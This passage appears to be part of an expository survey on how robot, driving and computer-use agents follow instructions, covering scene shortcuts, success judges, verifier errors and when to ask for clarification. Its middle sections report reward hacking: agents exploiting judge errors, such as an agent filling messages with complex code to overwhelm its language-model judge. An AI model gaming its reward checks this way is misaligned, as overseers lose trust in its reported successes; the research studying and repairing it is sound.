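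With the same numbers, amplifying the whole instruction can backfire. If the two effects are additive, the instruction contributes −0.3 in total, so the velocity without it would be −0.2. Guidance with $\omega = 1.5$ gives $-0.2 + 1.5 \times (-0.3) = -0.65$, which sends the arm further left.

On the full Object suite with moved targets, PSG raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share of tasks it completed from 16.6% to 40.8%. With PSG, it reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, whereas the unmodified model never reached it. On the original LIBERO tasks, PSG lowered success slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%, while CAG lowered it to 87.7%.

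PSG has less of an advantage when the instruction changes but the objects stay where they are. On the three LIBERO-CF suites that Zhang and colleagues tested, the success rate was 12.3% for π0.5, 18.2% with PSG, and 17.9% and 19.0% with the two versions of CAG. PSG also often failed when a target had moved more than 30 cm, reaching it half the time but completing only 13% of the tasks. It did not help with the BBQ sauce because there was no reliable grounding effect to amplify. All these results come from simulation, and the researchers chose $a$ and $b$ partly using starting positions that also appeared in the final tests.

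### Teaching the network to need the words

Guidance changes the output of a finished model. Lian and colleagues instead changed the training objective, adding a term that rewards

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, l)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log p(l \mid a, o) - \log p(l \mid o)$$

The term is large when the action reveals something about the instruction that the scene does not. If a scene allows two equally likely instructions, "put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove", the drawer instruction has a probability of 0.5. If seeing the arm move towards the drawer raises this to 0.9, the term is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If the scene allows only one instruction, both probabilities are 1 and the term is 0.

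The method, LangForce, raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. A change to the network's structure accounted for about two percentage points of this gain. In a real scene with four kinds of vegetable, LangForce picked and placed the requested one in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the same base model without it.

The formula also shows that this approach is limited where each scene has exactly one instruction, because the images already determine the words and the action adds no information about them. In practice, LangForce uses a language model's estimates, which leave some uncertainty about the words even in these scenes. But Lian and colleagues describe collecting ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental solution.

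*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds alternative instructions and movements to existing recordings of a moving robot, without new recordings. For example, where the robot turned right into a hallway, a vision-language model might suggest that it could have turned left to a door. The model writes an instruction for that alternative, along with a simple command, "turn left", which a separate policy converts into a short movement. The training data then contains the same image with two instructions, each paired with a different movement. Training on the expanded data doubled the success rate in tests with 27 instructions in three real environments.

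Teaching a model new tasks gets harder as the number of tasks grows, at least with modest training. After Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on demonstrations of one new task, it succeeded 90% of the time. When they trained it on five new tasks, it succeeded 28% of the time on those tasks. Training on sixteen lowered its success rate on them from 26.2% to 6.2%. Hou and Zhao conclude that current VLAs have a basic difficulty with varied instructions. But they tested each of the sixteen tasks only five times, and they updated only a small set of added weights on one consumer graphics card, so a larger training run might do better.

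Changing the training can also replace one fault with another. *APT* (2026) trains a policy without language first and adds the instructions in a second stage. On its hardest test, the policy went for the object named in the instruction 82% of the time, against 62% for π0.5. But when Zhang and colleagues moved the targets in LIBERO, it reached them only 54.9% of the time, against 62.6% for π0.5. Another method, task scrubbing, makes the visual signs of a task unreliable during training so that the network has to use the words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that scrubbing reduced shortcuts in scenes with two possible tasks, but shortcuts persisted in some training runs and performance on familiar tasks sometimes fell.

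### Several scenes for each instruction

When several instructions share a scene, a robot can't tell which task to do from the scene alone. But if "pick up the milk" always goes with the same movement, the robot can still memorise one movement per instruction and never look for the milk. This is why π0.5 can score 98% on the Goal suite, where ten instructions share one scene, and still go wrong as soon as an object moves.

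Guo and colleagues' benchmark, RoboFollow, illustrates this. It packs 75 training tasks into six scenes, which gives 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, more than four times the figure for LIBERO. After training on it, π0.5 chose the correct objects 99% of the time in scenes that test words such as "left of" and "behind". With an empty instruction, it chose correctly 16% of the time, so the training had made it use the words. But when the objects swapped places, its score fell to 46%, and when the instruction combined familiar words in a new way, to 58%. The other eight models also did worse under such changes, and neither LangForce nor guidance nor a stronger vision-language model closed the gap. (The nine models don't include the newer π0.7, whose developers report better instruction following from more varied data.)

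Chen and colleagues therefore vary the scene while keeping the instruction the same. In simulation, they mirror or shift the objects in a demonstration, transform the arm's path to match, and keep the result if the robot completes the task. They also train on the original and its altered version in the same update. This raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real robot, success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. Both models had trained on 400 demonstrations, so the gain came from how the demonstrations varied rather than how many there were.

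The images must also show which movement is correct. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes front to back, which changed the required path but left the main objects in similar parts of the image. Success on the original Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The robot could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and it couldn't distinguish the original scenes from the mirrored ones clearly enough to choose the right path.

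All of these methods concern which task the robot performs. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes performing the requested task from following instructions about how to perform it, such as a correction to a movement. It suggests that training data mostly use language to identify the task, so a VLA may learn to treat "pick up the cup slowly by the handle" as another name for picking up the cup.

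### Asking a car to turn left or go straight

Driving might seem less prone to this problem, since the same junction allows several routes. You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*, tested driving models with pairs of instructions that exclude each other, such as turning left and going straight. Both are safe and feasible, and the two runs begin in the same situation. With $s_0$ and $s_1$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the benchmark averages two scores over all pairs:

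$$\text{individual} = 100 \left\langle \frac{s_0 + s_1}{2} \right\rangle, \qquad \text{paired} = 100\, \langle s_0 s_1 \rangle$$

A car that always turns left gets 50 on the individual score for this pair and 0 on the paired score.

The main test has 64 pairs in simulated towns, each with three phrasings, for a total of 192. LMDrive had the best individual score of the six principal systems, 12.2, but completed no pairs. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each scored about 8 and completed 2 of the 192 pairs. Across the six systems, for 93.2% of the successful runs, the other run in the pair failed.

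That last figure mostly reflects how rarely the cars succeeded at all, so it doesn't prove that they had a fixed preference. If success on one instruction were independent of success on the other, about 91% of the successes would still be paired with a failure on the other instruction. A car may also understand the alternative instruction but carry it out badly, for instance by missing the parking space.

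Comparing predicted paths gives more direct evidence. In 441 pairs based on recorded driving, the reference paths for the two instructions were 3.96 metres apart on average, but the paths predicted by four models differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres. Changing the instruction barely changed where these models planned to go, which resembles the scene shortcut in robot arms. The experiment didn't block pathways or change the scene while keeping the instruction fixed, so it can't show what inside the models causes this.

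A good driving score can hide the problem, as a good LIBERO score does. In 30 pairs on reconstructed real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route, but it completed no pair. In one pair, the passenger asks the car either to keep its lane or to move to the left lane. The car kept its lane both times and scored 100 for driving on each run.

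## Telling the agent when it has succeeded

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns whatever its reward measures. If the reward were a driving score, a car that always kept its lane would have no incentive to learn to change lanes when a passenger asked. To train an agent on "move to the left lane" or "share my recent photo to my parents", someone has to turn the instruction into a test that a computer can run on every attempt.

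### Ways to test for success

The most direct option is code in the environment that checks the final state. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a collection of desktop tasks, software runs a list of checks on the machine after the agent stops. The reward is the share of checks that pass, so an agent that passes four out of five gets 0.8. The software tries to save the agent's work before running the checks, so an agent that forgets to save may still pass.

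Branavan and colleagues had a reward of this kind for Crossblock, a puzzle in which the player clears a grid by drawing lines through groups of squares. The goal is the same in every puzzle, so one test covers them all. The Windows help pages had no common goal, and checking whether each computer problem had been fixed was too difficult. Instead, the researchers checked whether at least one word in each sentence closely matched the label of something on the screen. If nothing matched, the system had probably made a mistake earlier, and the reward was −1. Otherwise, the reward was positive, rising with the share of words that the system used for commands and falling with the number of commands.

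The researchers acknowledged that a wrong screen can match by accident. For example, a sentence about an "Options" button matches any window that has one. With this reward, their 2009 system got 15 of 40 test documents entirely right. It got 21 right when people had annotated the correct commands for all 70 training documents, and 19 when they had annotated only 20 of them.

A system can also learn the test for success from examples. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) trains a network $D(c, s)$ to estimate the probability that state $s$ satisfies instruction $c$. The method, AGILE, gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever this estimate exceeds 0.5. The network's positive examples are instructions paired with finished states, such as a grid with a red circle directly above a blue square. Its negative examples are states the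 agent reaches while learning.

This becomes a problem once the agent gets good, because its successes enter the judge's training data as failures. The researchers therefore discarded the negative examples that the judge scored highest, and discarding the top 75% worked best. On 990 instructions about the positions of blocks, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on a reward the researchers had programmed. The best results needed more than 100,000 example states.

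AGILE's judge had a false positive rate of 20–50% early in training. The researchers suspect that these errors helped by giving the agent easier targets when it was still a beginner. The errors probably did little lasting harm because the judge kept learning from the agent's latest attempts, so a wrong state that had earned a reward could become a negative example.

The policy learns to achieve what the judge learns to recognize as success. When red squares became immovable, the policy's success rate on instructions about them fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further with the unchanged judge raised it to 69%.

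Large pretrained models make most of this training unnecessary. A language model can write a short program that, for instance, checks the phone's database for a sent message with the right photo. A vision-language model can watch the screenshots or a video and judge whether the agent succeeded. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes both approaches in robotics, along with an older one that compares the embedding of a video with that of the instruction. But a program can check the wrong place, and a model that sees only screenshots can miss that a file was never saved.

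### Rewarding steps along the way

An untrained agent that rarely reaches the goal through random actions learns almost nothing from a test of the final state, even a perfect one. Text can help by identifying intermediate events worth rewarding.

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh) rewards an agent for completing simple instructions whose completion tends to correlate with success on a harder one. For "put the red ball next to the green key", a useful simple instruction is "go to the red ball". ELLA uses one classifier to detect when the agent has completed a simple instruction and another to predict which simple instructions are relevant to the current task.

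The second classifier learns from the agent's own successes. If the agent visited the red ball and a blue box in one successful run, and the red ball and a yellow door in another, ELLA keeps only the red ball, which both runs share. This also removes some of the first classifier's mistakes, since a false detection is unlikely to recur in every run.

A bonus for visiting the ball could teach the agent to walk back and forth to it. ELLA therefore pays the bonus $\lambda$ at most once per simple instruction in each episode. If the agent completes the whole task, ELLA also subtracts the bonuses from the final reward:

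$$r'_N = r_N - \sum_{t \in T} \gamma^{t-N} \lambda$$

Here $N$ is the last step and $T$ contains the steps at which the agent received a bonus. The factor $\gamma^{t-N}$ corrects for discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 0.25 received ten steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 0.28 at the last step. A successful run thus has the same return as it would without bonuses, so the agent gains nothing from detours to collect them.

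Failed runs keep their bonuses, which means that $\lambda$ has to be small enough for even a slow success to be worth more:

$$\lambda \, |G_\ell| < \gamma^M r_M$$

$|G_\ell|$ is the number of simple instructions, and $r_M$ is the reward for finishing at step $M$, the most steps a good policy should need. In a one-room task with 36 simple instructions, setting $M$ to the episode limit of 128 steps gives a $\lambda$ of 0.015, which barely helped. Setting $M$ to 40 allows a $\lambda$ of 0.25, which sped up learning. Much larger values of $\lambda$ distracted the agent from the task.

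Mirchandani and colleagues tested ELLA on six kinds of task in BabyAI, the grid world that GLAM also used. It helped most when the agent had to do something specific before it could see any reward, such as picking up a key of the right colour to unlock a door. It made no difference when the simple instructions were nearly as hard as the full task. The gains were small for sequences of tasks with over 1.5 million possible instructions, because the agent rarely saw the same one twice and had few successes to compare. People had to choose the set of simple instructions, and the first classifier needed 15,000 positive and negative examples for each type.

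Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, built a system called Read and Reward that derives intermediate rewards from the manuals of Atari games. One language model extracts answers to questions such as what the objective of the game is and what happens when the player hits a ghost. A second model uses these answers to decide whether the player should hit a ghost to win. Each contact with a ghost then earns a reward of +5 if the model answers yes and −5 if it answers no.

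The researchers tested this on versions of three games that gave the score only at the end. With a learning method called R2D1, the manual raised the average score from −23 to −2 in Tennis, from about 2,000 to 3,000 in Ms. Pac-Man, and from 2 to 10 in Breakout. With the simpler method A2C, the gain in Ms. Pac-Man was about as large as the variation between runs. When the games gave their usual frequent rewards, the manual sped up learning but didn't raise the final scores.

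The manual identifies good and bad contacts, but the system still needs to detect them. For these three games, the researchers read the objects' positions from the game's memory, after labelling about 15 frames by hand. The system worked from the picture alone only in Skiing, where it sometimes merged the skier and a tree into one object and missed the collision. The researchers also wrote the question templates and limited the events to contacts with the player. Whether a contact counts as good depends only on the type of object, although touching a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is good after eating an energy pill.

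### When half of the rewarded attempts are failures

A judge's mistakes do the most harm when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail. On average, the judge accepts 47.5 successes and 47.5 failures, so half of the rewarded attempts are failures.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, writes $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate, the share of failures that the judge accepts, and $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate, the share of successes that it rejects. If the agent's success rate is $s$, then

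$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{s(1-\rho^-)}{s(1-\rho^-) + (1-s)\rho^+}$$

With the same judge and an agent that succeeds half the time, 95% of the rewarded attempts are real successes.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured these rates for agents that operate computers. They compared a vision-language model that views the run once, a checking program that a model writes for each task, and their own system, VeriCUA. VeriCUA first inspects the application, then lists what the task requires and looks for evidence on the screen and in files and databases. It treats the agent's message that the task is complete as a claim to check. The table shows the results on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks on which the agent succeeded about 45% of the time. The last column uses the formula above to estimate the results for a much weaker agent.

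| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accepted runs that really succeeded | Same, if the agent succeeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 75.0% | 27.9% | 68.2% | 12% |
| Program written by a model | 78.1% | 25.9% | 70.6% | 14% |
| VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 80.3% | 21% |

So a judge that is tolerable for evaluating a competent agent could be nearly useless for training a beginner. VeriCUA also gave no verdict on 22% of the runs, which count as rejections in the table. In training, a system could leave these runs out instead of assigning them a reward that may be wrong.

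These results use OSWorld's official checks as the ground truth, but such checks are sometimes wrong too. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic judgments with expert labels on over 1,300 runs by web agents and found that rule-based checks often reject valid runs. Some of the "failures accepted" in the table may therefore be successes.

Other researchers have also reduced errors by gathering more evidence. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a judge that raised accuracy on a revised version of OSWorld from 84.7% to 92.9% by inspecting the computer's state. For web tasks, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports false-positive rates of at least 45% and 22% for two earlier judges and close to zero for its own. Its judge writes separate criteria for each task and finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion,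 so it is less likely to miss a decisive moment in a long run.

### How training finds the judge's errors

These rates describe a fixed set of runs, but training changes what the agent does. If the errors were purely random, the agent could still learn to succeed, although slowly, because the 95% and 5% judge would give an average reward of 0.95 for a success and 0.05 for a failure.

But judges tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose the 5% of failures that the judge accepts are all attempts that leave the photo in an unsent draft. The draft takes six taps and sending takes seven. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the draft is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and the sent photo at most $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, so training favours the draft. As drafts become more common, the same judge's false-positive rate climbs from 5% towards 100%.

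An error can also spread without being quicker or easier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for language models. In the simplest policy, with a separate adjustable score for each behaviour, the reward gradient raises the score of an accepted behaviour $i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i (1 - p)$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the policy chooses it and $p$ is the total share of attempts that the judge accepts. If 30% of attempts end in a draft and 20% in a sent photo, the scores rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. The draft gains faster only because it was more common to begin with. In a neural network, behaviours share parameters, so learning to produce correct answers can also make accepted errors more likely, or less.

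Moya and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

They also proved that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect this, because the record of prompts, answers and rewards would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. Someone has to check some of the accepted answers in another way. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they checked all of them. These checks were always right, which would be harder to achieve for a robot or a phone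 assistant.

Training doesn't always amplify errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the false-positive rate fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. This sharing could reduce or increase exploitation of the errors, so the false-positive rate alone doesn't predict what an agent will learn.

### Exploited rewards in agents, and attempts at repair

Agents that follow instructions have exploited judges in several experiments. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used embedding similarity to reward agents for following instructions in games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it also collected rewards for falling off cliffs. The similarity score often stayed high when the researchers reversed a video, left out half of a task or put the steps in the wrong order.

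Their repair, BiMI, pays only when the similarity passes a high threshold, and it pays less for an instruction that seems to be fulfilled all the time:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \geq \hat{q}] - p(l),\ 0\big)$$

Here $p(l)$ is how often instruction $l$ passed the threshold in recent runs. If "climb the ladder" passes in 40% of steps, its reward is 0.6, while an instruction that passes in 1% of steps has a reward of 0.99. The table gives scores for one of the two reward models tested. The exploration bonus rewards the agent for seeing new things and doesn't use the instructions.

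| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Adding BiMI to the exploration bonus clearly helped in one game and made little difference in another, but in Crafter the agent did better without any reward from language. Huang and colleagues emphasise BiMI's improvement over the similarity reward instead. The judges were small models by current standards.

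The researchers also found that false positives hurt learning more than false negatives did. This may not hold everywhere, since *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites an experiment on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage.

Newer vision-language models have the same problem. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using the model Qwen3-VL to judge success. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the object.

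Their repair, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instructions before training begins. A second model sees a few demonstrations and the judge's mistakes on them, and proposes new wording. The system keeps the wording if it improves

$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority. On the can-placing task, the false-positive rate on the demonstrations fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of successes accepted also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Some of the new instructions describe objects incorrectly, such as calling a blue stick a "red stick", because the judge perceived them that way.

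The zero is less impressive than it looks because the system chose the wording on the same demonstrations, and their "failures" were only the unfinished parts of successful runs. They didn't include the odd things that a learning robot tries. Training is the better test, and there the method raised success by up to 40% in simulation. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original judge and about the same as with a success test that the researchers had defined by hand.

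A simpler remedy is to require more confidence from the judge. For robot videos, *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 videos labelled by hand, this produced far fewer false positives than asking for a plain yes or no. But an agent could still find a way to fail that the judge scores above a fixed threshold.

In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent that used software tools learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that judged them. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the style of the messages, but they did so after noticing the exploit, so the check wouldn't necessarily prevent the next one. A better judge may make exploits rarer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models to write answers, a weak judge's scores rose sharply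 while those of a panel of stronger judges levelled off. When the training used a strong judge, its scores and the panel's rose together.

### A correct test of the wrong goal

In the cases of the cliff, the nut and the unsent draft, the test of the stated goal was wrong. Anyone who looked at what happened would agree that the agent had failed, so more evidence or a better judge can help. But an agent can also pass a correct test of the stated goal by doing something the user did not want.

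Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether a block in the top corner of the grid is "above" one in the opposite bottom corner. They chose, arbitrarily, to count a block as above another only if it is directly above it. An agent that satisfies this rule every time may still disappoint someone who meant "anywhere higher up". Measuring the judge's accuracy would not reveal this mismatch, because accuracy is measured against the same rule. *Checking the Checkers* defines both error rates relative to the designer's intended reward, which may not be what the user intends.

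Rosset and colleagues try to narrow this gap by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that someone who wants a restaurant table booked through Resy would usually accept OpenTable, but that nobody wants an unrequested warranty added to a purchase. Their judge therefore checks separately for side effects that the task's criteria didn't anticipate.

These are assumptions about most users, but a particular user may have a voucher that works only on Resy. The photo of the birthday present raises the same problem, even if a judge accurately confirms its delivery.

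## Deciding whether to look, ask or assume

Suppose the user with the Resy voucher asks an agent to book a table. If the voucher is in the user's email, the agent can find it by looking. If it is a paper card in a kitchen drawer, the agent has to ask about it or assume that any booking site will do.

A short instruction can leave out facts that the agent can find in its environment, or wishes and circumstances that only the user knows. What the agent can find depends on what it has access to. An assistant that can read the user's calendar may learn that mom's birthday is on Friday, but it still has to guess whether the user wants to keep the present a secret until then.

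### Acting before reading

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells a shopping assistant to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. If the agent places the order without opening the cart, the user gets those too.

The researchers examined GPT-5-mini's failures in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate nine simulated everyday apps, and in ALFWorld, the text-based household environment. They took 30 random failures from each and checked whether the information the agent needed was already in its record when it acted.

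| Cause of failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information | 8 | 11 |
| The agent had the information but didn't use it | 20 | 10 |
| Other | 2 | 9 |

In AppWorld, the first row includes agents that wrote code to process a note without opening it to see its format, and agents that stopped exploring too early. One agent had to delete a payment card from every app, but it deleted the card from the first app and never checked whether the others stored it.

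For the ALFWorld figure, a script counted information as missing if the agent never saw the object it needed, or saw only one of the two it needed. Such an agent may have searched many cupboards and run out of time, so it didn't necessarily act too soon. The AppWorld figure is better evidence of acting before reading, although it comes from only 30 cases, which a language model sorted.

ACCORD, the researchers' remedy, adds a check before every action that changes something:

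1. The main agent proposes an action, such as placing the order.
2. The system pauses, and a second agent receives the proposal, the instruction and the record so far.
3. The second agent looks for relevant facts in the record and fills gaps with read-only calls, for example by listing what is in the cart.
4. If the evidence conflicts with the proposal, the system blocks the action and adds the evidence to the main agent's record. The main agent then proposes another action.

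The second agent is supposed to pass on evidence without adding its own opinion. Jiang and colleagues also tested having the model criticise its own proposals without checking the environment. This lowered GPT-5-mini's success on standard AppWorld tasks from 63.7% to 60.1%. The model often rejected good actions because of false assumptions about the apps.

The table shows success rates without and with ACCORD.

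| Model | AppWorld, standard tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% → 78.0% | 42.0% → 62.6% | 70.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 84.2% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% → 81.5% | 63.1% → 69.8% | 80.7% → 88.1% |

ACCORD also adds two instructions to the main agent's prompt, telling it to explore the environment before starting and to inspect contents instead of guessing them. On the harder AppWorld tasks, these instructions alone raised GPT-5-mini's success rate to 60.4%, and the second agent added only 2.2 points more. On the standard tasks, the second agent added 6 of the 14.3 points gained. Telling the agent only to explore at the start didn't help, probably because it didn't yet know which facts it would need.

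Looking has drawbacks too. By its tenth change to the standard apps, GPT-5-mini had made about 40 read-only calls with ACCORD and 24 without it, and the second agent uses additional tokens.

On AppWorld, the second agent is instructed to approve an action if it can't determine whether the action is correct, so it would approve a booking when the voucher is in the drawer. The agent can't discover the voucher by reading, so it needs a way to decide whether to interrupt the user.

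### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of a wrong guess is higher than the cost of the question. If the agent's best guess is right with probability $p$, a mistake costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, it should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose an instruction has two readings, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the penalty is 10 for a mistake and 1 for asking a question. Acting on the more likely reading has an expected penalty of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, so the agent should ask. If $p$ is the probability of the more likely reading, the break-even point is where $(1-p) \times 10 = 1$, or $p = 0.9$. Above that, the agent should go ahead without asking.

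Looking can make asking unnecessary. If the agent first checks the user's recent messages, at a penalty of 0.1, and finds something that raises its confidence to 95%, the expected penalty for guessing falls to 0.5. The total is then 0.6, which is less than the penalty for asking.

The formula gives every mistake the same penalty, but some mistakes are often worse than others. Sending the parents the newest photo when the user meant the one before may spoil a surprise, with a penalty of, say, 50. Sending the older photo by mistake has a penalty of perhaps 1, because the user can simply ask again. If the newest photo is the right one with probability 0.8, sending it has an expected penalty of $0.2 \times 50 = 10$, and sending the older one has an expected penalty of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. The agent should then send the older photo, even though the user probably meant the newest. If the penalty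 for asking a question were 0.5 instead of 1, asking would be better still.

The formula also assumes that every question gets a useful answer. If only half do, asking in the first example reduces the expected loss by 1 instead of 2. Asking itself adds a loss of 1, so it has no net benefit.

Agents can also state an assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes agents that ask, agents that state how they interpreted the query before answering, and agents that show no sign of noticing a gap. Stating an assumption works well for a report, since the user can reject the report and request another. It is less useful when the agent has already sent a message based on the assumption.

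Some assumptions aren't worth mentioning because a mistake would be easy to correct. When an instruction doesn't specify where an object is, the household planner by Korchemnyi and colleagues marks the location as "unspecified" and lets the robot use a rule of thumb, such as going to the nearest one. If the robot brings the wrong pillow, it can go back for the other.

### Reading the user's behaviour

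The user's actions can also narrow down the possible readings. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced an assistant called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), which infers a person's goal from what they do and say together. It treats the person as someone who is carrying out a plan and giving instructions that serve it. For a possible goal $g$, observed actions $a$ and an instruction $u$, the idea is Bayes' rule:

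$$P(g \mid a, u) \propto P(g)\, P(a \mid g)\, P(u \mid a, g)$$

A planning program estimates how likely the actions are for each goal, and a language model estimates how likely the instruction is given the plan.

Suppose someone is setting a table for either two or four people, which are equally likely at first. The person takes out two plates, walks to the table and says, "Can you get the forks?" If someone setting the table for two would do this with probability 0.8, and someone setting it for four with probability 0.2, the assistant can be 80% confident that it should bring two forks. The words fit both goals, so they add nothing here. But if the person says "a couple of forks", which might have a probability of 0.6 for the first goal and 0.1 for the second, the confidence rises to

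$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.96$$

With the costs from before, the assistant should ask in the first case and bring two forks in the second.

CLIPS chooses actions that keep the expected effort low across all the goals that are still plausible, so it doesn't have to settle on one. In a puzzle with keys and doors and in simulated household tasks, it was more accurate and helpful than both GPT-4V and a system that followed instructions literally, and its inferences closely matched people's. However, GPT-4V is now an old model. CLIPS also needs a formal model of the environment and a list of possible goals, which are hard to supply for an ordinary phone. And a user who asks an agent to share a photo may have done nothing beforehand to show which one they mean.

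### Calibrated requests for help

The asking rule needs a probability, and the number that a language model gives may not match how often it is right. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The language model first writes several possible next steps for a robot and assigns each a probability. KnowNo then decides which of them are plausible enough to keep:

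1. Collect $N$ practice situations in which people have marked the correct step.
2. For each, compute the score $1 - f$, where $f$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct step.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$, and let $\hat{q}$ be the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ when the scores are in ascending order.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

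With 99 practice situations and an error rate of 10%, $\hat{q}$ is the 90th score. If it is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. Suppose someone says "put the bottle in the drawer". If the model gives 0.5 to the water bottle and 0.4 to the juice bottle, both remain, so the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.15, only the water bottle remains, so the robot takes it.

The method guarantees that the remaining options include the correct one at least 90% of the time, on average over situations like those used for practice. This holds even if the model is badly overconfident, because the threshold then drops and the robot asks more often. But the guarantee can fail when the robot moves to an unfamiliar kitchen. The method also treats all errors alike. A 10% error rate may be fine for bottles but far too high for medicine, so someone still has to consider how much harm a mistake could do.

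### Removing details and watching what agents do

Researchers can test whether agents notice missing information by deleting it from a complete task description. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 reports of real software problems. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary, often without the error messages and code that a programmer would want. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered the agent's questions from the full report, or replied that it didn't have the information.

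In one experiment, agents received either the full report or the summary, with prompts that varied in how strongly they encouraged questions. A good agent should ask questions only when it receives the summary.

| Model and encouragement | Summaries for which it didn't ask | Full reports for which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18% | 3% |
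| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 100% | 0% |

Llama asked about nearly everything, so whether it asked had little to do with whether information was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the strongest coding models in the group. The researchers counted only questions from the first three turns, so an agent that noticed missing information later would count as having missed it.

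In another experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on the summaries was then 89% of its rate on the full reports, compared with 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama. So the models could often make good use of answers they wouldn't have requested on their own.

These are old models by late 2026, and the summaries left out more than real users tend to. But newer agents still make mistakes about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to judge when a question is worthwhile. Given a mix of vague and clear instructions, the agent asked about 85.6% of the vague ones and made the right decision in about 84% of all cases, which was better than the other methods compared.

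Whether an agent asks also depends on what the instruction leaves out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents that manage servers and other software infrastructure. They asked more often when the instruction didn't identify the target, for example which of several failed workspaces to delete, than when its purpose was vague. The agent could see the possible targets and ask which one was meant, but a vague purpose gave it nothing specific to ask about. In extreme cases, it guessed or left the task undone without asking.

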